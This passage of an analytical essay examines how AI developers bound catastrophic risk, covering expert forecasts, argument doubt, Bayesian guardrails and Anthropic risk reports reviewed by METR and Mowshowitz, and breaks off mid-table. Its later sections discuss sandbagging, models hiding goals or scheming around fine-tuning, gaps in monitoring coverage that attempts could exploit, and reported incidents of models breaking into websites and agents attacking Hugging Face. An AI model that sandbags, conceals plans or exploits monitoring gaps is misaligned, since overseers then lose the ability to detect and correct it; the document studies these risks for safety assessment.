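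The same 77 people estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Their median was again 0.3%, even though AI had by then met the condition under which the earlier panel's median rose to 1.5%. The respondents and the definition differed slightly, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that people's answers to "what if" questions are a poor guide to what they will think once the condition is met.

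The respondents also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as much. If the limit were 0.1%, the outbreak risk would be well below it according to the first group and at least ten times the limit according to the second. Whether the panel as a whole supports a bound therefore depends on how its answers are combined, which readers can't see from the median alone. Even if the other three quarters of the panel had answered zero, the highest quarter would have kept the mean at 0.25% or more, above the 0.1% limit.

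Parry and colleagues then used a method close to Cooke's. They scored everyone on 12 questions with known outcomes and looked at the most accurate fifth, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median forecast for the outbreak was 0.18%, and it fell to 0.10% after its members learned the results of the trial. Among all those who answered the second survey, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers moved closer together. Some of this agreement may come from imitation, because respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results.

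It will take a long time to find out which figure is right. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would take about 350 years without an outbreak just to halve the odds that it is 0.3% rather than 0.1%.

### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

Experts who distrust such numbers often use words instead. In 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, had meant a probability of about 65%. He asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

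Publishing a scale that defines verbal probabilities does not fully prevent readers from misunderstanding them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%. In a 2014 study by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people in 24 countries read sentences from IPCC reports and took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. They therefore overestimated the probability meant by "very unlikely". Their interpretations were closer to the official meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the phrase.

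In their methodology, Murray and colleagues object that predictions using words like "significantly" are hard to prove wrong, so nobody learns from their failure. If a developer predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten and damage stays level, reviewers can see the mistake and look for its cause. A prediction of "significant" damage could be defended whether damage rose tenfold or stayed level. This objection is relevant to the verbal risk levels that the EU's Code of Practice allows.

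Verbal probability scales can also be too coarse to show whether a risk is below a safety limit. The lowest category on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%. A developer and a reviewer who both followed the scale could agree that a catastrophe was exceptionally unlikely even if one of them meant 0.01%, which is below Clymer and colleagues' limit of 0.1%, and the other meant 1%, which is above it.

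## How does doubt about the argument limit the bound?

A developer and a reviewer may agree on a number, such as a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and the number may still be far too low. It is the risk on the assumption that the developer's argument is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a decision-maker needs the risk without that assumption:

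risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose the developer claims that the risk of catastrophe is one in a million, but the argument has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the risk would be 10% if the argument were flawed. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about one in a thousand. Almost all of this comes from the possible flaw, so lowering the claimed risk to one in a billion would barely change the total.

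The correction matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. In Ord and colleagues' example, an allowance for error that raises a 0.001% risk to 0.002% would raise a 10% risk only to 10.001%.

Neither new input is easy to estimate. An argument can be flawed and still have a true conclusion. In the cyber example, the test tasks might miss an important skill that the model happens to lack. The 10% therefore has to cover the combined chance that the model is dangerous after all, that someone uses it to attack, and that the attack succeeds.

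### How often do careful arguments fail?

Ord and colleagues start with how often papers are retracted. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. Based on a statistical model, the rate would be an estimated 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed papers is probably higher.

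"Probing the Improbable" divides errors in an argument into three kinds. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The theory may be right but the model built from it may be incomplete. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Or the calculation may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

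Their main example is a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had considered whether the collider could create "strange matter" that would consume the Earth, and put the risk below 2 in a billion a year. The physicists' argument took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is more than a million times the bound it was meant to establish.

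Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but anyone alive to make it must live on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion a year. Because a flawed argument can have a correct conclusion, the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument is flawed.

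No comparable record exists for AI safety cases, so a developer who puts the chance of a flaw at 1% has little basis for that figure. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) describes the expensive analyses that support claims of very rare accidents in older industries as "so often wrong".

If a developer claims a risk of 10⁻⁷, doubt about the argument pushes the estimate up, because almost any other figure is higher. For ordinary estimates, however, Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw might as easily mean that the risk is lower than claimed.

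Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no bound could be good enough. One reply is that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. A later analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider did this with three arguments: such black holes should evaporate; if they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge; and if both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars would still show that the black holes grow too slowly to matter.

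A developer could likewise back up an inability argument with a control argument. If each had a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent, both would fail in one case out of 10,000. But a common cause of failure limits the gain, as it does with repeated test campaigns. If sandbagging has a 0.5% chance of defeating both arguments, they fail together at least fifty times as often.

### What 99% confidence supports

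The developer may be unable to say how bad things would be if the argument failed. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out what the developer can still claim. The question came from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The reactor's shutdown software was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands (occasions when it had to act). Experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough, and the regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident in the stronger claim could treat the weaker one as certain.

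Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's failure probability is at most y, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic opinion that fits this statement puts the failure probability at exactly y if the claim is true, and at 1 if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy.

The expert can use this figure as a bound because no opinion consistent with their statement gives a higher one. Ord and colleagues' formula gives the same figure if we assume the risk is 100% when the argument is flawed.

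| Confidence in the claim | Claimed failure probability | Bound it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.01% | 5.01% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 99% | 0.00001% | 1.00% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 99.91% | 0.01% | 0.10% |

The bound cannot be lower than the doubt x. A developer who is 99% confident that the chance of catastrophe is below 10⁻⁷ can therefore support no bound below 1%, which is ten times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues suggest. A weaker claim held with more confidence can support a lower bound. For example, 99.95% confidence that the chance is below 0.04% supports a bound of 0.09%.

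Assuming that a false claim means certain failure is very pessimistic, and a developer with evidence for a lower ceiling on the failure probability can use that instead. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, imagine a newly certified system with a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁹. If assessors are 99% confident in the claim and sure that the true figure is at most 10⁻³, the bound is about 10⁻⁵. That is much lower than the 1% bound that comes from assuming certain failure, but still 10,000 times the claimed figure. Bishop et al. suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much, to get realistic inputs.

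### How safe operation improves the bound

The formula's worst case is a system that always fails, so a single success rules it out. Further successes make other high failure probabilities implausible. After n successes, the most damaging possibility left is usually a failure probability of around 1/n, which is low enough that the system could have succeeded every time by luck.

Bishop and colleagues calculate the effect for an expert who starts with 90% or 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.05%:

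| Demands without a failure | Bound from 90% initial confidence | Bound from 99% initial confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.05% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 2.68% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

The bound never falls below the original 0.05%, however long the system runs, because the expert has given no reason to think the failure probability is any lower. It can fall lower if the expert also thinks the system might have no faults. If 90 of the 99 percentage points of confidence are for a system with no faults, the bound after 1,000 successes is 0.0032%.

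For an AI model, the counterpart of "no faults" is H1 (absent), since a model without the capability cannot cause harm that requires it. A long safe record could then support a very low bound if, as Bishop and colleagues' proof requires, past demands represent future ones and someone notices every failure.

Both conditions are hard to meet for AI misuse. A year in which nobody tried to attack a power grid with the model says little about a year in which someone does, and investigators may never learn that an attacker used it. The numbers also improve slowly when each trial is a year long. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that the yearly chance of catastrophe is at most 0.01%. The same method gives these bounds:

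| Years without a catastrophe | Bound on the chance in the next year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01% |
| 1 | 0.26% |
| 2 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.09% |

The developer would need four safe years to get below 0.1%, and would probably have replaced the model by then. It would also have exposed the public to the model for those four years before it could support the bound. Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they could help reviewers discover sooner that a claim is wrong.

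### Doubts add up across a safety case

A safety case contains many claims, and each is uncertain. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims all being true, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

If the developer doesn't know how the ten claims are related, it can guarantee only 50% confidence that all of them are true, because the ten doubts of 5% add up to 50% if no two claims are ever false together. The confidence stays at 95% only if all ten claims are false in the same circumstances. To get the total doubt down to 0.1% without any assumption about how the claims are related, the developer would need an average doubt of 0.01% per claim.

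These figures measure confidence in the argument. In Ord and colleagues' formula, a total doubt of 40% is the probability that the argument is flawed. It is not the probability of catastrophe, because the model may be harmless even if a claim is false. The developer still has to multiply it by the risk if the argument is flawed.

### Putting numbers on the cyber case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries this arithmetic on the cyber template. It uses Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Users of the method first build an argument in which the evidence supports the conclusion step by step. They then look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step might be wrong, and answer each one or change the argument or system to address it. Finally, they decide whether the remaining doubts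 are small enough to accept. They should assign a number to the argument only after it has passed these checks.

Barrett and colleagues chose a small part of the case, the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three supporting claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within another five, and the company shuts the model down within one more. It also has four side-claims, one of which is that a test of the shutdown procedure was realistic.

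In one example, the evidence for the three claims has invented probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and the four side-claims have invented probabilities between 70% and 90%. Multiplying all seven gives a confidence of about 17%. Adding the seven doubts (100% minus each probability) gives 150%, and because this exceeds 100%, the guaranteed confidence is zero.

The low results follow from the invented inputs, so they don't show that the developer's real plan would fail. Working backwards from a target confidence depends less on those inputs. The developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components to be 95% confident in this part of the safety case, and about 99.99% in each to be 99.9% confident. One of these components is a prediction that executives will shut down a profitable product on time. The full safety case is much larger than this part.

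Barrett and colleagues used a small OpenAI language model to simulate a panel of 50 experts and get probabilities for such judgements. They first tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions with known answers. It was better calibrated than a public forecasting site but avoided extreme probabilities, so it would be of little use for distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01%.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight doubts in the cyber template. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the doubt that a model might scheme and get around fine-tuning. If the developer accepted that figure and could not reduce it, it could be at most 81% confident in any argument that needs fine-tuning to work against scheming. The panel's answers varied little between runs, but consistent answers from simulated experts aren't necessarily accurate. Barrett and colleagues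 expect further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of these doubts.

Under this method, a developer that states a hidden assumption adds another claim with some doubt attached, so the calculated confidence in the argument falls even though the argument is now easier to check. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result by hand to compensate, but the final figure then depends on another judgement.

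Barrett and colleagues propose several improvements:

- **Outside challengers.** People who do not work for the developer should search for defeaters, because a team writing its own safety case has a motive to find it convincing.
- **Diverse support.** Two lines of evidence that could each support a claim alone may raise confidence in it, whereas an extra claim that must also be true lowers it.
- **A probability inside the claim.** The developer could argue that the chance of damage above a stated amount is at most a stated percentage. This is weaker than claiming that the model adds no cyber risk, so the evidence may support it with more confidence.
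- **An order of work.** Staff would first deal with doubts that threaten the logic of the argument or could force large changes. They would score the rest by how likely each doubt is to prove justified and how much confidence would rise if it were refuted, then divide by the effort of investigating it.

In their example, doubt about detecting attacks scores 1.38 and doubt about executives' willingness to shut the model down scores 0.85, so staff would investigate detection first. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers mainly for comparisons like this, such as finding the weakest part of a case, and Barrett and colleagues agree. The total is too unreliable to use as an absolute figure, so the probabilities are used to produce a ranking instead.

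### The case against numbers

Some safety engineers doubt that confidence should be a number at all. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway examined the proposed methods for quantifying it. According to Barrett and colleagues, the two found that advocates usually illustrated a method with an example and did not test it by experiment or against historical cases. Some methods gave implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

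Practitioners seem to share this view. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with assurance cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably turn qualitative evidence into a single number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks, which can represent how claims depend on one another, and had found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

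Bloomfield and Rushby think Assurance 2.0 avoids Graydon and Holloway's criticism because it applies numbers only to arguments that people have already checked, and combines those numbers cautiously. This answers only part of the criticism, because careful arithmetic cannot correct a bad estimate that the argument starts from, and nobody has yet tested whether cases with a calculated confidence of 95% are right 95% of the time.

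A different defence is that decision-makers have no alternative. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk management often has to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to use rough numbers when deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't show that the risk is no higher than those numbers.

The objections to numbers also don't help a developer that wants to claim a 0.1% bound. If nobody can say how likely the argument is to be wrong, the developer can't show that this chance is small enough. The developer could still present a qualitative case, but would have to drop the numerical bound or find other evidence for it.

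### The most dangerous hypothesis that is still plausible

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a bound that does not require picking the right hypothesis. They designed it for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks those that are too risky. The program uses many hypotheses about the world, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause harm. It discards the hypotheses that have become too improbable given the evidence and takes the highest harm probability among the rest as the bound.

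To decide which hypotheses to keep, the program lists them from most to least probable. It keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything above it. Here is an invented example:

| Hypothesis | Probability after the evidence | Share of the total so far | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 0.001% |
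| B | 7% | 7.2% | 0.1% |
| C | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| D | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% |

Averaging over all four hypotheses gives a 0.38% chance of harm. If α is 1%, the program discards D and the bound is 5%. If α is 0.1%, it keeps D and the bound is 50%.

Bengio and colleagues prove how small α has to be. Let δ be the chance of error that the user will tolerate. The true hypothesis stays on the list at every point in time, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

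α < δ × (prior probability of the true hypothesis).

Suppose each of the four hypotheses had a prior probability of 25%. For a 5% chance of error, α must be below 1.25%, and a value just under that still excludes D and gives a bound of 5%. For a 1% chance of error, α must be below 0.25%, which no longer excludes D and raises the bound to 50%. To get a lower bound, the user has to accept a higher chance that the bound is wrong.

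That chance of error also counts towards the risk. If the guardrail allows an action only when its bound is at most 0.1%, and the bound may fail 1% of the time, the overall chance of harm could be as high as 1.1%. This is x + y − xy again, with δ as the doubt. A developer that wanted an overall limit of 0.1% would need δ to be below 0.1%.

The approach suits a failed capability test because it works even when the evidence cannot distinguish H1 from H3 (sandbagging). If H3 is still plausible, the bound is at least the risk under H3, even if H1 ranks far above H3. The developer can lower the bound only by finding evidence that makes H3 improbable enough to discard, or by adding safeguards that reduce the risk if H3 is true.

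The most important of the proof's several assumptions is that the true hypothesis is on the list with a prior probability above zero. If it is missing, the guarantee fails for every value of α. Adding the catch-all hypothesis does not fix this, because nobody can say how likely harm is under it. The only safe figure to assume is 100%, which becomes the bound whenever the catch-all is plausible enough to keep.

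The list must also be countable, meaning that one could number its items, and the program must calculate the probabilities correctly. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent observations that all come from the same source. The program picks the hypothesis with the highest product of probability and harm. After enough data, the harm probability that this hypothesis assigns is at least the true one, though the theorem gives no figure for how much data is enough. An AI system that changes its behaviour as it learns does not produce independent observations, so this result doesn't cover it.

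In a simulated test of the method, an agent chose repeatedly among ten actions, and an "explosion" ended the game if the reward was too high. The program had 1,024 hypotheses about the rewards, all equally probable at the start, and the true one was always among them. A guarantee with a 5% chance of error would therefore need α below about 0.005%. With very small values of α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion and earned little. With values close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the hypotheses, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse.

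A real guardrail would have to consider far more hypotheses, and Bengio and colleagues list the resulting problems as unsolved. It would need to approximate the probabilities, probably with a neural network, and find a cautious hypothesis quickly enough to check each action. The network's errors would be another source of doubt about the bound, and an AI system that proposes actions might learn to find the ones whose risk the network underestimates.

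## What have AI developers and their reviewers based their risk levels on?

Published risk assessments of real models mostly give their conclusions in words such as "very low". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has released a series of these assessments since 2025, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several. These documents explain the reasoning in enough detail for readers to check the evidence for the conclusions.

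The first misalignment safety case was a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, meaning a model's misuse of its access inside an organisation that relies on it. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) says the work took six months, involved hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report on Claude Opus 4, with nine pathways to catastrophe. Bowman says that current models can do "a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them, so Anthropic could not rely solely on the argument that the model was incapable of causing serious harm.

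Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic meant the models pose no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Readers have to decide how large a "significant" risk is.

### Four levels in February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers all of the company's models, including those it uses only internally. It gives a level for each of four threats:

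| Threat | Level |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon, made by individuals or small groups | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon, made by better-resourced groups | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

For each threat, Anthropic assesses both the marginal risk its models add and the "absolute risk", which it defines as the risk if every AI developer had similar models and practices. Absolute risk is broader in scope than marginal risk, but Anthropic still describes its level in words rather than numbers.

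Anthropic focuses on sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by 50% or more in relative terms. It doesn't give the original likelihood, so readers can't calculate the absolute increase. A 50% increase would add half a percentage point if the original likelihood were 1%, and five percentage points if it were 10%.

The report also describes two hypothetical situations. Sabotage with this effect would be "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely. It would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the report, was somewhere in between. It was good but not fully reliable at tasks that take a specialist hours, and it worked both with and without human operators. The two situations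 mark the ends of a scale but do not show how quickly the risk rises between them.

### A survey of 16 employees

Automated research received the lowest of the four levels. The worry is that AI could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that people could lose control of the AI systems doing the research. Anthropic's inability argument was that Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to fully automate the work needed in key fields. The company used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields because it knows AI research best.

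Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, scoring too high for them to measure further progress, so the argument could not rest on the model failing a test. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

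Someone who chose that answer said only that the capability was more likely to be absent than present. As with the comparisons among H1 to H4, this gives an upper limit of 50%. METR also notes that the answers fit any risk between 0% and 50%. More answers would not lower this limit, because employees who all thought the probability was 40% would choose the same option as employees who all thought it was 0.1%.

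Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations but found no sign of strong pressure on the employees. It also noted that Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk. If some of the other 11 employees had misread the question in the opposite direction, Anthropic would not have found out.

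Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) published two versions of its review and recommends the original, which counts this discrepancy as a significant issue. The later version leaves it out because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

The wording of the survey may also have affected the answers. Its introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" Anthropic's next safety level, and a label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considers these problems minor. It is more concerned that employees may misjudge how AI affects their work, and it bases this concern on its own randomised trials of AI and programmers' productivity.

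The argument would still be incomplete with better answers, because two of its steps lack support. Anthropic gave no explicit reason to expect that AI research will be automated before dangerous work in fields such as biology is. METR thinks this order is probably right but says it lacks the expertise to check. The argument also covers only full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the research direction.

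### Why METR accepted the conclusion anyway

METR agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low, but it calls Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". If METR had relied on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR relied instead on its own evaluations, which include estimates of how long a software task Opus 4.6 can complete, and on the model's public record. People had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic also privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and data on the pace of its progress. METR found these useful but still needed the evidence from outside Anthropic.

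If the model could automate a field, the strength of the public record as evidence depends on the chance that someone would have done it and others would have noticed. If that chance was 90%, months without a report would give a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lower a 10% probability that the model has this capability to 1.1%. If the chance was only 50%, the same record would lower the probability to 5.3%. The 50% figure can't be dismissed, because a company that had automated its own research might keep quiet about it.

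This evidence also did not exist when Anthropic released the model. It can support a later judgement that the release was safe, but a developer deciding whether to release its next model has no such record for that model. The developer would have to argue that the new model is similar enough to the old one for the old record to apply.

In its ratings of the individual claims, METR agrees that Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research and that the risk is very low. But it is "uncertain" whether the first claim is enough to show that the risk is even low, and Anthropic's argument needs that step.

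For future surveys, METR recommends including more participants, wording questions neutrally, and either offering an option such as "<1% chance" or letting participants choose any percentage. If all 16 employees had chosen "<1%", their stated limit would have been 50 times lower. But it would still have been an opinion, and 16 people who work on the same model at the same company could easily make the same mistake.

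### Better aligned and more dangerous

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed the company's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. It called Mythos Preview Anthropic's best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that behaves most as its developers intend, yet put the risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

These statements are compatible because a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. Suppose a new model is half as likely as the old one to make an attempt (0.1% instead of 0.2%) but four times as likely to succeed (4% instead of 1%). Its overall risk is 0.004%, twice the old model's 0.002%, so ranking models by alignment doesn't rank them by risk.

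Anthropic estimated the chance of an attempt from its alignment tests, training records and experience with earlier models. It separately estimated the chance of success from its monitoring and security. The company also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant danger at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but that more capable models would require greater rigour.

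Anthropic bases what it calls a continuity argument on its experience with earlier models. None of those models had shown signs of consistently pursuing dangerous goals, so the company's training methods probably tend not to produce such goals, and a similar new model probably lacks them too. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than earlier jumps.

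It also acknowledged that the argument fails if a model decides it must not be caught and avoids any noticeable action for months, because its record would look the same as a harmless model's. Anthropic thinks this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and earlier models because they were bad at hiding their goals, so the continuity argument depends on a judgement about what those models could hide.

The company's levels for misalignment risk, including sabotage, have changed as follows:

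| Assessment | Level |
|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026, Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Low |

The April entry shows that the risk can rise while still being rated "very low". Without a stated upper limit for that level, readers cannot tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or became ten times as large. The June entry corrects the summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which originally gave the alignment risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) changed this to "very low" on 25 June to match a later section of the card.

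### Words in an equation

The August report contains the most formal argument in the series. It defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that nobody prevents, and considers eight pathways to harm, such as a model undermining safety research or copying itself to outside computers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a critical commentary, goes through the August report's claims one by one.

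Anthropic divides the risk from these pathways into three parts:

- **Known misalignment**, which the company has reason to think exists.
- **Unknown pervasive misalignment**, which would affect the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations.
- **Unknown context-dependent misalignment**, which would appear only in situations narrow enough for tests to miss.

For each part,

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

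Anthropic fills in the equation with words:

| | Known | Unknown pervasive | Unknown context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it occurs | High | Very low | Low, for these two rows combined |
| Expected harm if it occurs | Low | No level given | |
| Share that nobody prevents | Low | Somewhat low | Low |

Mowshowitz calls the equation an accounting identity. It is true by definition, so the conclusion depends entirely on the words used for its terms. In the second column, one reader might understand "very low" as 0.1% and "somewhat low" as 20%, while another understands them as 5% and 40%. Anthropic gives no level for the harm, so both readers have to assume that the misalignment would cause a catastrophe if nobody prevented it. The first reader then gets a risk of 0.02% and the second gets 2%, a hundred times as much. The IPCC's "very unlikely" goes up to 10%, so the second reader's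 5% is a plausible interpretation of "very low".

The total must also include harm through unlisted pathways and harm from deliberately engineered misalignment. Anthropic rates the engineered risk as "low". Mowshowitz points out that this alone makes the total at least "low", because a sum of risks cannot be smaller than any of its parts. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a level of "very low", and that it chose "low" because of its increased uncertainty.

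### The claim that supports most of the others

Many of these levels depend on the claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities, the abilities a model would need to deliberately defeat the company's oversight. If a model can't hide a harmful plan and nobody has seen one, there probably isn't one. Not having seen a plan is much weaker evidence if the model might be able to hide it.

Anthropic's evidence is that the models do badly on tests of whether they can reason without writing their thoughts down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, and choose the right moments to misbehave. But a model with strong covert capabilities might do badly on these tests on purpose. Phuong and colleagues' tests of stealth had the same weakness. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's claim is probably true for now but will become less certain as models improve. Anthropic says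 it might be wrong about the level of covert capabilities, and that many of its other claims would then fail.

This makes the claim a possible common cause of failure. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.01% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false. If the claim has a 2% chance of being false, the total risk is 0.11%. Adding more arguments that depend on the same claim would not reduce that risk.

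Anthropic expects monitoring to limit the damage a misaligned model could do. It argues that such a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that some attempts would take place where the company is watching, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. The August report gives monitoring figures that can be used to examine this argument. One monitor covers all the written reasoning from the most common agent software and 5% of the reasoning from other work in which the model uses tools. A second covers a quarter of the potentially important steps taken by the most common coding agents. An extra check covers only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools.

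Suppose a monitor recognises half of the harmful attempts it reads. If it reads a quarter of the traffic, it catches one attempt in eight, and its chance of missing every attempt is 26% after ten attempts and 0.1% after 52. If it reads only 0.2% of the traffic, it catches one attempt in a thousand and has a 95% chance of missing all 52.

The result therefore depends on where the model makes its attempts. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough situational awareness could predict some of the gaps in monitoring coverage. When the company asked Mythos 5 and Model 2, its most capable internal model, to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, neither named the ones that would let a model turn monitoring off. That is mildly reassuring, but a model planning to use those weaknesses would also have left them out.

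The monitoring system's second stage reduces the number of false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the genuine cases. People then review about 50 cases a week. If the second stage discards genuine cases at random, repeated attempts would still expose a model. Mowshowitz worries that the errors follow a pattern, in which case a model that escaped detection once could keep escaping it.

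He also objects that Anthropic had already failed to notice a serious problem. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they broke into real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This happened during testing, so it doesn't measure how well Anthropic monitors everyday internal use, but it is direct evidence against the assumption that staff would notice if something went badly wrong.

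### Are eight pathways enough?

Anthropic claims that its eight pathways sufficiently cover the ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Its main evidence for this is that it thought carefully about the question and found no other pathways of comparable importance. This is a no-alternatives argument, and one organisation's failure to find others is weak evidence that its list is complete.

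The list of pathways has also changed, from nine in the 2025 pilot to eight in the February report and six in the April update, though the April update excluded outside use because few customers had access to Mythos Preview. Such changes are normal when researchers revise a risk model, but they show that there is nothing special about the number eight.

Mowshowitz mainly objects to how Anthropic used the list. Showing that it has safeguards against eight dangers is evidence about a ninth only if the eight are like a held-out test set, meaning examples the designers did not see while building the safeguards. Anthropic knew the eight and prepared for them, so its success with them may not carry over to a danger it hasn't thought of.

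He gives the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as an example of what the list could miss. He thinks most of the damage, including damage to OpenAI's own training process, was incidental and did not come from a model that set out to sabotage anything. Anthropic's threat model concentrates on intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes, so an incident like this could have the same effects as sabotage without being covered by the argument.

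A developer could test its list of pathways by publishing it, waiting for incidents, and counting how many fit one of them. Catastrophes might not follow the same pattern as minor incidents, but the count would be evidence from cases the developer had not chosen.

### Comparing Model 2 with its predecessors

Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, without a jump as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Two of the company's own measures give different impressions of the gap. On a general index of capability, Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On CoBench, a set of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, the models found the underlying cause this often:

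| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
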